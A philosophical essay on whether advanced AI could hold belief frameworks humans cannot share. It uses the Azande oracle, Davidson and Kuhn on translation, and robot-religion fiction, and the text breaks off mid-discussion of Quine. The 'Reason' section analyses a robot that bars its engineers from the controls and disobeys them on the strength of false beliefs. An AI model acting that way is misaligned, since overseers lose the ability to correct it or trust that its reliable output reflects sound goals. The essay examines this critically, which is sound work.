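# Could advanced AI reason within belief frameworks that people cannot readily share?

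## What would it mean for a machine to hold a belief framework that people cannot share?

A belief framework is the set of basic assumptions, concepts and rules of evidence that determines what counts as a reason or an answer for whoever reasons within it. Human communities have different frameworks, sometimes very different ones. Now that AI systems write, argue and do research in ordinary language, philosophers and computer scientists ask whether such a system could reason within a framework that people do not hold, could learn only with effort, or could not grasp at all. People often confuse the question of whether humans could understand the machine's framework with the question of whether they could check its conclusions. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found. Conversely, a person can follow a line of thought and have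 no way to test its conclusion.

### Belief without consciousness

"Belief" is used here in the thin, functional sense defined in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026). A model believes something to the extent that treating it as believing that thing helps explain and predict what it does. Suppose a travel assistant stops offering trains on a certain line, suggests buses instead, and warns a customer to allow more time. Saying that it believes the line is closed explains this behavior and predicts what it will do with the next customer, even if the line is actually open.

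Some philosophers think that real belief requires more. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the wider dispute over what these systems can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so it is unlikely to be settled soon. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers offers a more cautious term, "quasi-belief", that can be used in the meantime. A system quasi-believes something if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretivists hold that meeting this condition is what believing is, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new term, as Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

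This thin notion applies very widely. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) allows that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. But a thermostat has no belief framework, because a framework requires many connected beliefs, some of which govern how the others change.

None of this depends on whether machines are conscious. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether artificial systems could have welfare, nearly all theories of belief allow a belief to exist without any accompanying experience. People, for example, still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are fast asleep. Readers who are sure that machines have no minds can replace "belief" with "quasi-belief" without changing the question.

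### The beliefs that other beliefs hang on

The idea of a framework draws heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, notes from the last year and a half of his life that were published posthumously in 1969. Wittgenstein was responding to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know that he had two hands and that the Earth had existed long before his birth, among other things. Wittgenstein thought "know" was the wrong word, because nothing Moore could cite as evidence was more certain than the claims themselves. A historian dating a charter, for example, examines the parchment, the handwriting and the names of the witnesses. She does not check whether the Earth existed in the twelfth century, and if she seriously doubted it, she would have no way to date anything.

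A basic assumption, as the term is used here, is a belief that people use to test other beliefs but do not normally test. Wittgenstein compared such beliefs to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn. These beliefs can still change, and he also compared them to a riverbed, which shifts over time, though much more slowly than the water.

He then imagined people who consult an oracle where others would consult a physicist, and wondered whether calling them wrong is anything more than using one way of judging to attack another. At some point, he thought, people run out of reasons to give and turn to persuasion. An anthropologist had already lived among people who more or less fitted this description.

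### The poison oracle

Edward Evans-Pritchard (2005), in *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*, the Brazilian edition of a study first published in English in 1937, describes the Azande of central Africa as he found them in the late 1920s. They attributed most misfortunes to witchcraft, a power they believed some people inherit as a substance in the body, but they also recognized ordinary causes. If termites ate through the supports of a granary and it fell on somebody, they accepted that termites had brought it down and used witchcraft to explain why it did harm. The article *Witchcraft* calls this a theory of causation in which witchcraft works together with natural forces.

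The Azande consulted *benge*, a poison made from a forest creeper, to find out who was responsible. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes the poison as similar to strychnine, and the oracle as the highest authority in Zande matters. The operator, usually a boy between twelve and sixteen, gave the poison to a fowl while someone asked a yes-or-no question, having decided beforehand which answer the bird's death would mean. A second fowl was then given the poison with the question reversed, and the verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived.

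The two tests contradicted each other about half the time, as one would expect if roughly half the birds died whatever anyone asked. Evans-Pritchard found that the Azande expected contradictions and had explanations ready. He lists eight: someone had gathered the wrong variety of creeper or broken a taboo; witchcraft or sorcery had interfered; the owners of the forest where the creeper grew were angry, or the spirits were; the poison was too old, or use had spoiled it. Most of these explanations draw on the very beliefs that a European reader would expect the contradictions to undermine. Errors even counted in the oracle's favour, because if it went wrong only when some outside power interfered, it must be very accurate the rest of the time.

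The Azande tested batches of *benge*, their oracle poison, but assumed that properly prepared *benge* answers questions. They might order a doubtful batch to kill a fowl if it was good and to spare the fowl if it was useless, and when four medium-sized birds in a row survived, they threw the batch away. Evans-Pritchard once asked what would happen if someone kept dosing a bird that the oracle ought to spare. His informant was not sure, supposed that it would burst sooner or later, and would not accept that the extra poison would kill it unless somebody suddenly reversed the question. Trickery does not explain any of this, because the operators worked in full view and a man who rigged the test would only have misled himself about who was trying to harm him.

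So the framework was coherent and could absorb contrary evidence almost without limit. Evans-Pritchard thought that any argument capable of demolishing the oracle would, once translated into Zande ways of thinking, support the entire structure. Yet he learned the framework, and in the field he ran his household by the oracle's verdicts and found this as satisfactory as any other method. The philosopher Peter Winch notes in *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*, the Spanish version of his 1964 essay, that Evans-Pritchard even had trouble shaking off Zande ways of thinking and returning to what he regarded as a clear view of things. Evans-Pritchard's advantage over his hosts was that he had a second framework to compare with theirs. *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* treats that awareness of alternatives as the difference between "open" and "closed" thought.

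Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande reasoned logically from premises that did not agree with reality. Winch accepted most of his description but objected to this conclusion. He took a passage in which Evans-Pritchard sums up Zande thinking and swapped the Azande and the Europeans. In Winch's version, Europeans are immersed in a sea of scientific notions, and any argument against their scepticism serves to confirm it once they have put it into their own terms. The reversed passage reads about as well as the original. Winch argued that saying the Europeans are nevertheless right would require a standard of agreement with reality that belongs to neither side, and Evans-Pritchard had used the standard of science.

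Evans-Pritchard and Winch also disagreed about an apparent contradiction in Azande beliefs. The Azande believed that witchcraft passed down the male line, and a family could have a dead man's intestines examined for witchcraft-substance to clear its name. One positive result should show that the whole clan were witches, and one negative result should clear them all, so a few results of each kind across the clans would prove both that everybody was a witch and that nobody was. The Azande saw the force of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. Evans-Pritchard attributed this to a lack of theoretical interest. Winch thought the mistake was the European's, for treating a way of coping with misfortune as though it were a scientific theory.

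Winch held that people's ideas must be checkable against something independent of them, and that particular magical beliefs and procedures may well be irrational. Still, a critical reply with the same English title as his essay, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, suggests that philosophers have stretched Wittgenstein's notion of a language game (a practice with its own rules for using words) much further than he would have approved, for instance to shield religion from outside criticism.

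Winch's argument seems strongest where a verdict decides what people do. If the oracle warns against a journey, nobody sets out, so the warning is never tested. The argument is much weaker where believers and outsiders can both observe the outcome. The Azande held that a man who married on a false verdict would soon lose his wife, and a Zande and a European can both see whether she is alive a few years later. They would still disagree about what her survival meant, but an outsider who doesn't believe in witches could count how often such predictions came true without settling that disagreement.

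### Four ways of not sharing

Evans-Pritchard came to understand a framework that he did not accept, which is the mildest way of failing to share one. When he arrived, he had not yet learned the framework, though he could. English speakers are in the same position, on a very small scale, with Russian, whose speakers must choose between one word for lighter blue and another for darker blue. This example comes from *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a search for alien concepts, meaning distinctions that a model uses and that nobody can put adequately into human terms.

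A framework might also be impossible to translate. A person could perhaps grow up in it or join it and still be unable to state it in English. The Azande case gives a faint hint of this, since Evans-Pritchard could not properly express his doubts about the oracle in their language, in which nobody had ever needed to formulate such doubts. A language that could not be translated at all would be much stranger, and Donald Davidson argued that the idea makes no sense. Finally, a framework might be beyond human capacity, just as a dog will never understand what a mortgage is, however long it lives with people.

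"Cannot readily share" covers all four cases. The word "readily" includes those where people would only need to be convinced or to study, but it understates the difficulty in the other two. The cases are easy to confuse. For example, if a model held assumptions that most people reject, that would be no evidence that people could not understand them.

### Goals, skill and opacity

An AI system can have goals foreign to people without having a foreign belief framework, just as a burglar and a householder can agree about everything to do with locks. Chalmers distinguishes between an AI system believing that a war has broken out and having war as its goal. Superior skill does not require a foreign framework either. A chess program that beats every human player follows the same rules and wins by the same checkmate. Its moves may baffle people for years, but people still agree on what would count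 as a good move.

Opacity causes more confusion. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the list of some 100,000 numbers that describes her, the network's ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and the roughly 150,000 weighted connections between them, but she still cannot tell why she got 550. SmartCredit may simply be responding to her late card payments, as a human assessor might. Lucie's problem is that she cannot find out what the network is doing. An alien concept would remain a problem even after people had found that out. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, researchers might know where in the network a representation occurs, when it is active and what happens when they alter it, and still be unable to say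 what it represents.

### What is inside a language model

Like neural networks generally, SmartCredit passes numbers through layers, each of which combines them according to adjustable weights and hands the results to the next. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model, or "model", is a much larger network that learns in this way to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. Training on prediction alone produces a model that can continue almost any document in almost any voice. Post-training then uses examples, ratings and rewards to train it to behave like an assistant. Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe one account in which the first stage teaches the model a range of characters and the second selects and refines one of them.

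Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Chalmers places standing beliefs, which people keep even while asleep, in the weights and momentary judgements in the activations. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that tracks some property. The textbook example of meaning as direction comes from early work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Some features demonstrably affect behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues cite one linked to refusing requests. When researchers removed that direction, the model refused far less often, and when they added it, the model refused more.

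Interpretability is the study of what such internal states represent and how they produce a model's behaviour. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to tell what a system believes. As Chalmers points out, if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. He would like to see "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system. To identify a framework, researchers would also need to know which of the recorded beliefs the system revises and which it holds fixed while revising them. Many current methods also start with a category that people supply, such as sentiment or truthfulness, and look for its counterpart in the activations, so they work well for finding human concepts but poorly for finding any others.

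A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. It may contain calculations, false starts and corrections. These written steps can affect the result because each new piece of text becomes part of the input for the next. But a chain of thought may leave out what the model takes for granted, since a reasoner has the least occasion to write down its basic assumptions. Evans-Pritchard warned that he was analysing behaviour more than belief, because the Azande had little theory about their oracles and felt no need of one. He worked out their assumptions largely by watching how they used poison to consult the oracles.

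## What do stories about machine religions show?

Evans-Pritchard had to infer the Azande's basic assumptions as an outsider, but a writer who invents a machine can state its assumptions outright. This makes fiction convenient for thought experiments about foreign frameworks. Science fiction writers have run many of them since the 1940s, often about religious robots. In some of these stories people fully understand the machine's way of thinking and reject it, while in others no human could follow it.

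The best-known story about a machine religion is "Reason" by Isaac Asimov, which appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1941. Asimov was a self-declared sceptic and rationalist. According to *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (Googe, 2017), a thesis on his robot stories, he considered what gods robots would believe in and how they would approach their creators.

### A robot looks for its maker

"Reason" takes place on a space station that collects sunlight and beams the energy to Earth and other planets. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, have assembled a robot, QT-1, which they call Cutie, from parts shipped from Earth. If it can run the station alone, people will no longer need to work there. QT-1 is a week old and has never left the station.

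Powell shows QT-1 the stars and explains that one bright dot is a world of three billion people, where he and Donovan come from. The robot does not believe him. *Lessons from Isaac*, a commentary on Asimov's stories from the standpoint of AI safety, sides with the robot. It argues that the engineers' account is convincing only to someone who already knows that Earth exists, because to anyone else it is an enormously complicated hypothesis, and the engineers, stuck on their station, lack the evidence such a hypothesis needs.

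QT-1 spends two days thinking and comes back with an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It thinks, so it exists.
2. Something must have caused it to exist.
3. No being can create another being superior to itself.
4. QT-1 is superior to people. They are soft, they regularly fall unconscious, they run inefficiently on food, and small changes in temperature or air pressure impair them. QT-1 is made of strong metal, never sleeps and wastes almost no electricity.
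5. So people did not make QT-1.
6. Its maker must be more powerful than it is.
7. Everyone on the station serves the Energy Converter, so the Energy Converter made QT-1. The robot calls it the Master.

Powell groans that he has a robot Descartes on his hands. Like QT-1, the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes started from the certainty of his own thinking. He then argued for God's existence from the principle that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. QT-1's rule about superior beings closely resembles that principle.

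The argument holds together as far as the denial that people made QT-1, but the later steps are weaker. Even if no being can make its own superior, the maker could be QT-1's equal and need not be more powerful. The Converter qualifies only if the maker has to be somewhere on the station and being served is a mark of power. The argument depends mostly on the rule about superior beings, which QT-1 calls self-evident. As *Lessons from Isaac* points out, the robot assumes the rule instead of deriving it, and the rule is false, because people did make QT-1. The rule is a basic assumption in Wittgenstein's sense, because QT-1 uses it to judge what the engineers say without ever testing the rule itself.

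Powell has also told QT-1 that people once ran the station by themselves, robots then took over the routine work, and QT-1 is to replace the last human executives. QT-1 accepts all of this but fits it into its own account, in which the Master made people first, as the easiest type to form, then ordinary robots, and finally QT-1.

QT-1 converts the other robots, who kneel before the machinery and declare that there is no Master but the Master and that QT-1 is his prophet. When Donovan spits on one of the machines, the robots carry him out, and QT-1 bars both engineers from the control room.

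### Stars, books and a robot made to order

The engineers now try evidence. Powell asks why some of the dots outside turn into discs when QT-1 looks at them through a telescope. QT-1 answers that the beams go to those dots, so the telescope magnifies them for easier aiming, while the other dots receive no beam and don't need magnifying. Powell then asks why a telescope reveals extra stars. QT-1 loses patience and calls them an optical illusion, claiming that the senses are no match for reason.

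Next they spend hours building a simple robot in front of QT-1. When they switch it on, the new robot climbs off the table and asks where it should start work. QT-1 says that they have only put together parts that the Master made.

Donovan expected this to settle the matter, but assembling the robot on the table showed at most that people can make a simple one. QT-1 could have granted that and still believed that nobody can make his own superior.

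The remaining evidence is the books in the station's library, which explain where robots come from. QT-1 has read them all. It thinks the Master wrote them to comfort people, who need some account of their existence and cannot reason their way to the true one. Once QT-1 believes this, no human testimony can count against the Master.

The Azande protected their oracle in much the same way, though they did test doubtful batches of poison. Nothing in the story suggests that QT-1 would accept any observation as a test of the Master. QT-1 also leaves more unexplained than the engineers do. It knows that the beams always go to the same few dots and move when the dots move. But when Donovan asks what the beams are for, it can only reply that some of the Master's purposes are not for it to probe. *Lessons from Isaac* finds this retreat into worship out of character for such a determined reasoner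 and suggests that Asimov needed it for the plot.

Powell finds nothing wrong with the robot's logic. He tells Donovan that anyone can prove anything by logic with suitable postulates, and that Cutie's postulates differ from the engineers'. In his view, people adopt postulates by assumption and keep them by faith, so nothing in the universe can shake them.

Powell is right that arguing about the conclusions was useless while the robot held to its rule about superior beings. But he is too pessimistic about postulates in general. That evening, when Donovan begins to wonder whether the robot might be right, Powell tells him they will find out whether Earth exists when the relief ship comes. A robot willing to board the ship could find out too.

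UNC Charlotte's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a set of teaching notes, treats the quarrel as a disagreement about what counts as knowledge. QT-1 is the rationalist, who trusts deduction from what it takes to be obvious, and the engineers are the empiricists, who trust observation. The notes add that, across the robot stories as a whole, the engineers could also be considered rationalists, because they diagnose every faulty robot from the Three Laws of Robotics, which they never question. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two.

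"Reason" is about a framework that people understand but do not accept. Powell could recite QT-1's creed, and he suggests sending new robots of the same type to learn it from QT-1 before they go to work on other stations.

### The beam stays in focus

An electron storm is about to pass straight across the beam to Earth. If the beam wandered by a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, it would burn hundreds of square miles, and the engineers can only watch through the port. Afterwards QT-1, feeling sorry for them, brings them the day's readings, and Powell sees that it kept the beam on target throughout, far more steadily than it needed to. QT-1 does not know what "focus" means and kept all the dials at equilibrium because it believed the Master wished it.

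Donovan still asks how anybody can trust the station to a robot that does not believe in Earth. Powell asks whether QT-1 can handle the station, and then says, "Then what's the difference what he believes?" They leave QT-1 to its faith. They do not warn the man who relieves them, and tell him only that he won't have to bother much with the controls.

QT-1 does its work perfectly even though its beliefs are false, so perfect work does not show that the worker's beliefs are true. Its framework and the engineers' happen to lead to the same action. Powell is right that the engineers, too, only ever followed the dials, and nobody watching the needles could have told whether the operator was protecting a planet or serving a god. In real life, a sailor who thinks that the stars turn around the Earth can still steer by them.

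But Powell is relying on one storm, during which the instruments worked. If a gauge had stuck, an engineer would have heard from the receiving station that the beam was drifting, and shut it off. QT-1 thinks the receiving station is a human fantasy, so it would have had no reason to look beyond the gauge and might have held a faulty needle steady while the beam burned a city. Its false beliefs did no harm on the task the engineers observed, but they can infer little from that about tasks on which the two frameworks would lead to different actions.

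Powell answers that QT-1 has been following the Three Laws all along without knowing it. It can hold the beam steadier than people can, so keeping them out of the control room protects human lives, and the law against harm outranks the law of obedience. If he is right, the robot should protect Earth whatever it says about the Master. *Lessons from Isaac* argues that this is not reassuring, because everything then depends on rules that the robot does not know it has, with no second safeguard if they fail. The theory also does not explain the other robots very well, because these simple machines would have had to foresee that obeying QT-1 was the best way to keep people safe.

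The farewell scene is also a problem for Powell's theory. QT-1 believes that the engineers will cease to exist once they leave the station, yet it lets them go with a sigh. A robot that acted on that belief and could not allow people to come to harm would have stopped them. Powell's theory therefore works only if some part of QT-1 takes account of Earth while QT-1 sincerely denies that Earth exists. It is then hard to say what QT-1 believes in the functional sense, because its speeches fit faith in the Master while its conduct, if Powell is right, fits concern for people on a planet it calls an illusion.

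The engineers also keep their own assumption when evidence seems to contradict it. When the robots first disobey, Donovan insists that they must obey, and Powell says there is probably a reason, which they will learn too late. By the end Powell has found a reason, and he takes the apparent breach of the Second Law as evidence for the First. Winch rewrote a passage about the Azande so that it described Europeans, and he could have rewritten a passage about QT-1 to describe the engineers. Powell has better grounds for his belief than QT-1 has, since people deliberately built the laws into the robot.

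### A logician and a saint

Anthony Boucher's "The Quest for Saint Aquin" came out ten years after "Reason" and is partly a reply to it. A technocratic government has banned religion. The pope, in hiding, sends a man called Thomas to find the body of Aquin, a preacher who converted great numbers of people and whose corpse is said never to have decayed. Thomas rides a talking robot donkey, the "robass", and they argue about faith on the way. Casual Debris (2023) notes in a review that the robass has heard of a robot on a space station who worshipped a God of robots and would not believe that a man had made him, which is plainly QT-1. Nahin (2014) explains in *Religious Robots* that the saint's name plays on that of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian famous for his logical proofs of God's existence.

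Thomas finds Aquin's body, which has not decayed because Aquin was a robot. People had built it to reason flawlessly, and its reasoning led it to believe in the God of the Catholic Church. Unlike QT-1, which denied that people had made it, Aquin accepted this and reasoned from its makers to their maker. The robass urges Thomas to announce a miracle and hide the fact that Aquin was a robot, but Thomas refuses to base the faith on a lie.

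Aquin shares the pope's framework, and there is only the mildest kind of gap between Aquin's framework and that of the government, whose officials know what Christianity is and forbid it. Aquin and the robot in "Reason" both pride themselves on their logic, but they arrive at different gods, and the difference starts with what each accepts about its own origin. Boucher, a Catholic himself, decided where Aquin's flawless logic would lead, so the conversion doesn't show that the proofs are sound, though a Catholic reader may take it as a tribute to them. Flawless logic guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Boucher tells readers very little about the premises.

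The roboticist Robin Murphy (2018) writes in *Project Pope* that a real machine's logic can be mathematically correct and still give a wrong answer if the axioms in its store of knowledge are wrong. She mentions another story, "Articles of Faith", in which a robot takes a pastor's statements as facts and deduces that robots have souls. She is writing about systems in which people enter the axioms by hand, and expects that they will always contain some error. Large language models learn from text instead, but they too can reason correctly from false premises.

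### A religion built from knowledge

Murphy (2025), in *Knowledge before faith is the motto of a robot pope*, describes Clifford Simak's novel *Project Pope* (1981) as imagining a future in which logic unifies religion. The novel's robots try to collect knowledge before they believe anything. On a planet called End of Nothing, they have spent a thousand years building a computer pope. According to the Simak bibliography's entry *Project Pope*, human psychics called Listeners travel to other worlds in their minds and record what they experience on "knowledge cubes". The robots feed the cubes to the pope, hoping to find what is true across all cultures and so arrive at a universal religion.

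The machines want a religion for an ordinary reason. In a passage that David Switzer's review *Project Pope* quotes, a character explains that religion was a part of human life that strongly appealed to them, but they had been shut out of it elsewhere.

The computer pope's knowledge is an example of a framework that people could learn but have not. The cubes hold experiences that human minds have had, so a person could presumably take in any one of them, but nobody could take in a thousand years' worth. The difficulty is quantity, and more time or a good summary would reduce it.

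The robots' motto, "Knowledge before faith", becomes hard to follow when a Listener named Mary claims to have found Heaven. Someone has to decide whether such a vision is evidence, and of what. The pope cannot settle this by adding another cube, because the same question would arise about that cube. The robots need some rules of evidence before they can count anything as knowledge. According to Murphy, the place that looks like Heaven turns out to be something else. The robots could discover this by looking more closely, but they could not use the same method to establish that it is the right one.

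### What do simulated people owe their programmer?

"Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve"), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, reviews an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who raises thinking beings called "personoids" inside a computer. They have no bodies, and their surroundings are mathematical. The piece appears in *Vacío perfecto* (Lem, 1971), the Spanish edition of *A Perfect Vacuum*, a collection made up mainly of reviews of books that do not exist. *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości*, a Polish article on Lem's vision of the human future, counts the personoids among fiction's inhabitants of virtual worlds who do not know they are synthetic. It connects such stories with George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who denied that houses and mountains exist apart from being perceived.

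Dobb listens as the personoids develop philosophy. Some of them ask whether anybody made their world and what they would owe him if so. One argues that a maker who leaves his existence in doubt cannot fairly demand belief, or punish those who thought honestly about it and were not convinced. It concludes that the personoids should work out how to treat each other without appealing to a maker. Dobb agrees. He does not think he has earned their gratitude and does not intend to reveal himself. He also knows that their world will end when the university stops paying for the electricity.

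People may never be able to imagine what it is like to live among mathematical objects. Yet readers can easily follow the personoids' argument, and many will have met something like it in human books about God. Lem's story therefore illustrates that a strange experience of the world does not automatically bring a strange way of reasoning about it. The simulated beings lack a fact that their maker has, and unlike QT-1, the best of them admit that they cannot settle the question by thinking. Philosophers have asked whether people might be in the same position.

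### Minds that people cannot follow

Stanisław Lem tried the hardest case in "Golem XIV", part of *Imaginary Magnitude*. The American military builds a series of computers to plan strategy, but one of them, GOLEM XIV, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. Its first lecture is about human beings, whom it regards as an accident of evolution. In a later one, about itself, it says that intelligence rises in levels with gaps between them, and that a mind that crosses a gap loses touch with the minds below. Eventually it stops speaking, and nobody can find out why. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Lem, Stanisław* describes Lem's radical doubts about whether people can communicate with one another, let alone with another civilisation, and GOLEM's silence seems to reflect the same doubts.

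However, readers can follow most of GOLEM's lectures. GOLEM is supposed to be simplifying for its audience, but Lem had no unsimplified version to work from. In a note on the story, Lem says that many of GOLEM's views on the accidental creation of man are his own, put with more emphasis and pathos. He does not share its opinion that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant. While writing, he also came to think that a mind could exist without a personality, and he has GOLEM say that imitating a particular character would constrain it. That idea is strange, but a person thought of it and other people can discuss it. Lem says that GOLEM's other thoughts are beyond human capacity, so he can't show them to readers.

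Ted Chiang avoided this problem by leaving the superior minds off the page. His story first appeared in *Nature* as "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), and he renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for twenty-five years. Enhanced people called "metahumans" now do all the science and share it directly from brain to brain. The journals print translations into human language, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. The metahumans are not machines, but the ordinary humans in the story are in the position that "beyond human capacity" describes.

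In the story, human scientists have turned to interpreting metahuman science. Some decipher metahuman publications. Some take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, rather than to make their own. Others observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, such as a huge collider under the Gobi Desert that gives off puzzling neutrinos. Critics compare this work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools are already available. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), from the physics blog 4 gravitons, describes the arrangement as oddly similar to how science already works.

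Chiang is more careful than Lem about what people in this position could and couldn't do. Experiments have confirmed one human reading of some ten-year-old metahuman papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility, so people can check at least some results from a science they are unable to practise. But they study the collider with a portable neutrino detector that metahumans designed and that people do not understand either, so any interpretation based on its readings depends partly on trust. A working device is evidence that its makers got something right, but users cannot infer what that was just from the fact that it works, as the engineers could not infer QT-1's beliefs from its steady beam.

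The limit in Chiang's story is also narrower than it looks, since the science is out of people's reach because of how their brains developed. Metahumans begin as human embryos and are changed by a gene therapy that doctors must perform before the brain's nerve cells start to form. Parents who choose it become unable to understand their children as they grow up. The editorial's narrator hopes that somebody will find a way to upgrade adults gradually. If that worked, people could learn a framework that had been beyond their capacity.

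### Why fictional gods look familiar

A single coherent story is enough to refute a general claim. In "Reason", QT-1 does its job perfectly without understanding what the job is for, which is a counterexample to the claim that perfect performance requires such understanding. QT-1 doesn't have to be real, but the story has to be coherent, and the objections about the other robots and the farewell scene leave some doubt about whether it is. The example of the sailor with the wrong astronomy makes the same point without those problems.

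Stories are of no use for estimating how likely anything is. The beam stayed on target because Asimov wanted it to. He could have had it burn a hundred square miles of Earth without changing a word of QT-1's creed, and Powell's question about what difference beliefs make would then have sounded very different.

These stories are also a poor guide to what a machine's religion would be like, because they borrow from human religion. QT-1 has a creed modelled on the Muslim profession of faith, Boucher's robot is a Catholic saint, and Simak's robots want a pope and think they may have found Heaven. In one reading, from the UNC Charlotte notes, Asimov's robots are human beings in disguise who make up stories about where they come from. People's reactions to fictional machines also follow an old pattern. In *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, Geraci finds in these reactions the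 mixture of fear and attraction that the theologian Rudolf Otto described in 1917 as the experience of the holy.

Calvin University's *About The Theology of Robots* summarises a talk arguing that machines can replicate human behaviour, so they might well believe in God, pray and sin. This is plausible for a machine that does replicate human behaviour, but whether every advanced machine would is in dispute. Stories cannot settle the question, because writers have to make their machines resemble people for readers to understand them. Lem (1973), in *Remarks Occasioned by Dr. Plank's Essay "Quixote's Mills"*, wrote that a literary work is both strange and familiar, and that readers can understand it thanks to the familiar part. A faithful transcript of reasoning that no human could follow would be unreadable, so the absence of such religions from fiction is no evidence that machines could not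 have them. The familiar machine religions that do appear in fiction also can't be used as evidence about religions that people attribute to real AI agents.

This leaves a writer with few ways to present a wholly foreign mind. Chiang describes one from the outside. Lem has his machine, GOLEM, fall silent, and the people around it cannot tell whether it has risen to a higher level or broken down. Readers who feel sure that GOLEM is still thinking have taken the idea from Lem. A real machine would have no author to supply that idea, so people would need some other reason to believe there was any thought behind its silence or unintelligible output.

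## Could a machine's beliefs be impossible to translate?

When GOLEM went silent, the people around it could not tell whether it was still thinking. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that untranslatable speech would leave its hearers no better off. If nobody could ever interpret a stream of sounds or symbols, nobody would have grounds for calling it language or for crediting its source with complicated beliefs. Davidson was attacking an idea about science that Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had made famous in the 1960s.

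### What happened to "mass"

Kuhn held that a scientific revolution changes what words mean as well as what scientists believe. Scientists keep using words such as "force", "mass" and "cell", but some of these words now refer to different things, and scientists have no neutral vocabulary for comparing the old theory with the new one. He and Feyerabend called such theories incommensurable, a term from Greek mathematics for lengths with no common measure.

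In Newton's physics, a body's mass stays the same however fast it moves, and its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. A body's rest mass does not depend on its speed, but multiplying it by the velocity gives the wrong momentum. Its "relativistic mass", a notion physicists now mostly avoid, gives the right momentum but grows as the body speeds up. Whichever of the two a modern physicist uses to translate Newton's word "mass", one of Newton's principles comes out false. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) suggests that translation may also fail in the other direction, because the later notion of mass may not be fully expressible in the earlier language.

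Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Philosophers who talk this way are usually referring to conceptual schemes, the systems of concepts that thinkers use to sort experience. If two schemes can't be translated into each other, a belief held in one may have no counterpart in the other.

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, noticed that the examples offered as evidence of different conceptual schemes could each be described in a single language. Kuhn brilliantly described what science was like before a revolution in the language of the scientists who came after it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated" with each other, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Such differences may be important, but Davidson wanted to know whether anybody could make sense of a difference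 too great to describe in a single language.

### No translation, no language

Davidson began by tying conceptual schemes to languages. A German speaker and an English speaker can share a scheme because people can translate between German and English. A truly different scheme would need a language that does not translate into ours. Davidson thought that separating schemes from languages would only double the problem, since one would then have to imagine a mind with its own categories using a language with another set.

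Could there be a language that nobody could translate into English at all? Davidson believed that any evidence that an activity cannot be interpreted is also evidence that it is not speech. He admitted that this claim had little appeal without an argument, so he looked for another way to recognise a language, one that did not require translating anything.

Philosophers had supposed that a language either organises the world (or experience) or fits it. Davidson compared organising the world to organising a closet, which means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. A person told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone would be bewildered. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by picking out things in it. If English speakers also pick out those things, translation can start with them.

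Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that people do not understand what it is for foreign sentences to be true independently of translating them, so they cannot explain what "true but untranslatable" would mean.

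### Ketches, yawls and charity

That left the milder possibility that one part of a language translates and another part does not. To deal with it, Davidson borrowed a thought experiment from W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a linguist facing an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. Quine called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", tries the word out when other animals appear, and notes when the speakers agree. Even a long record doesn't settle the meaning, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of a rabbit, and the speakers might be talking about those.

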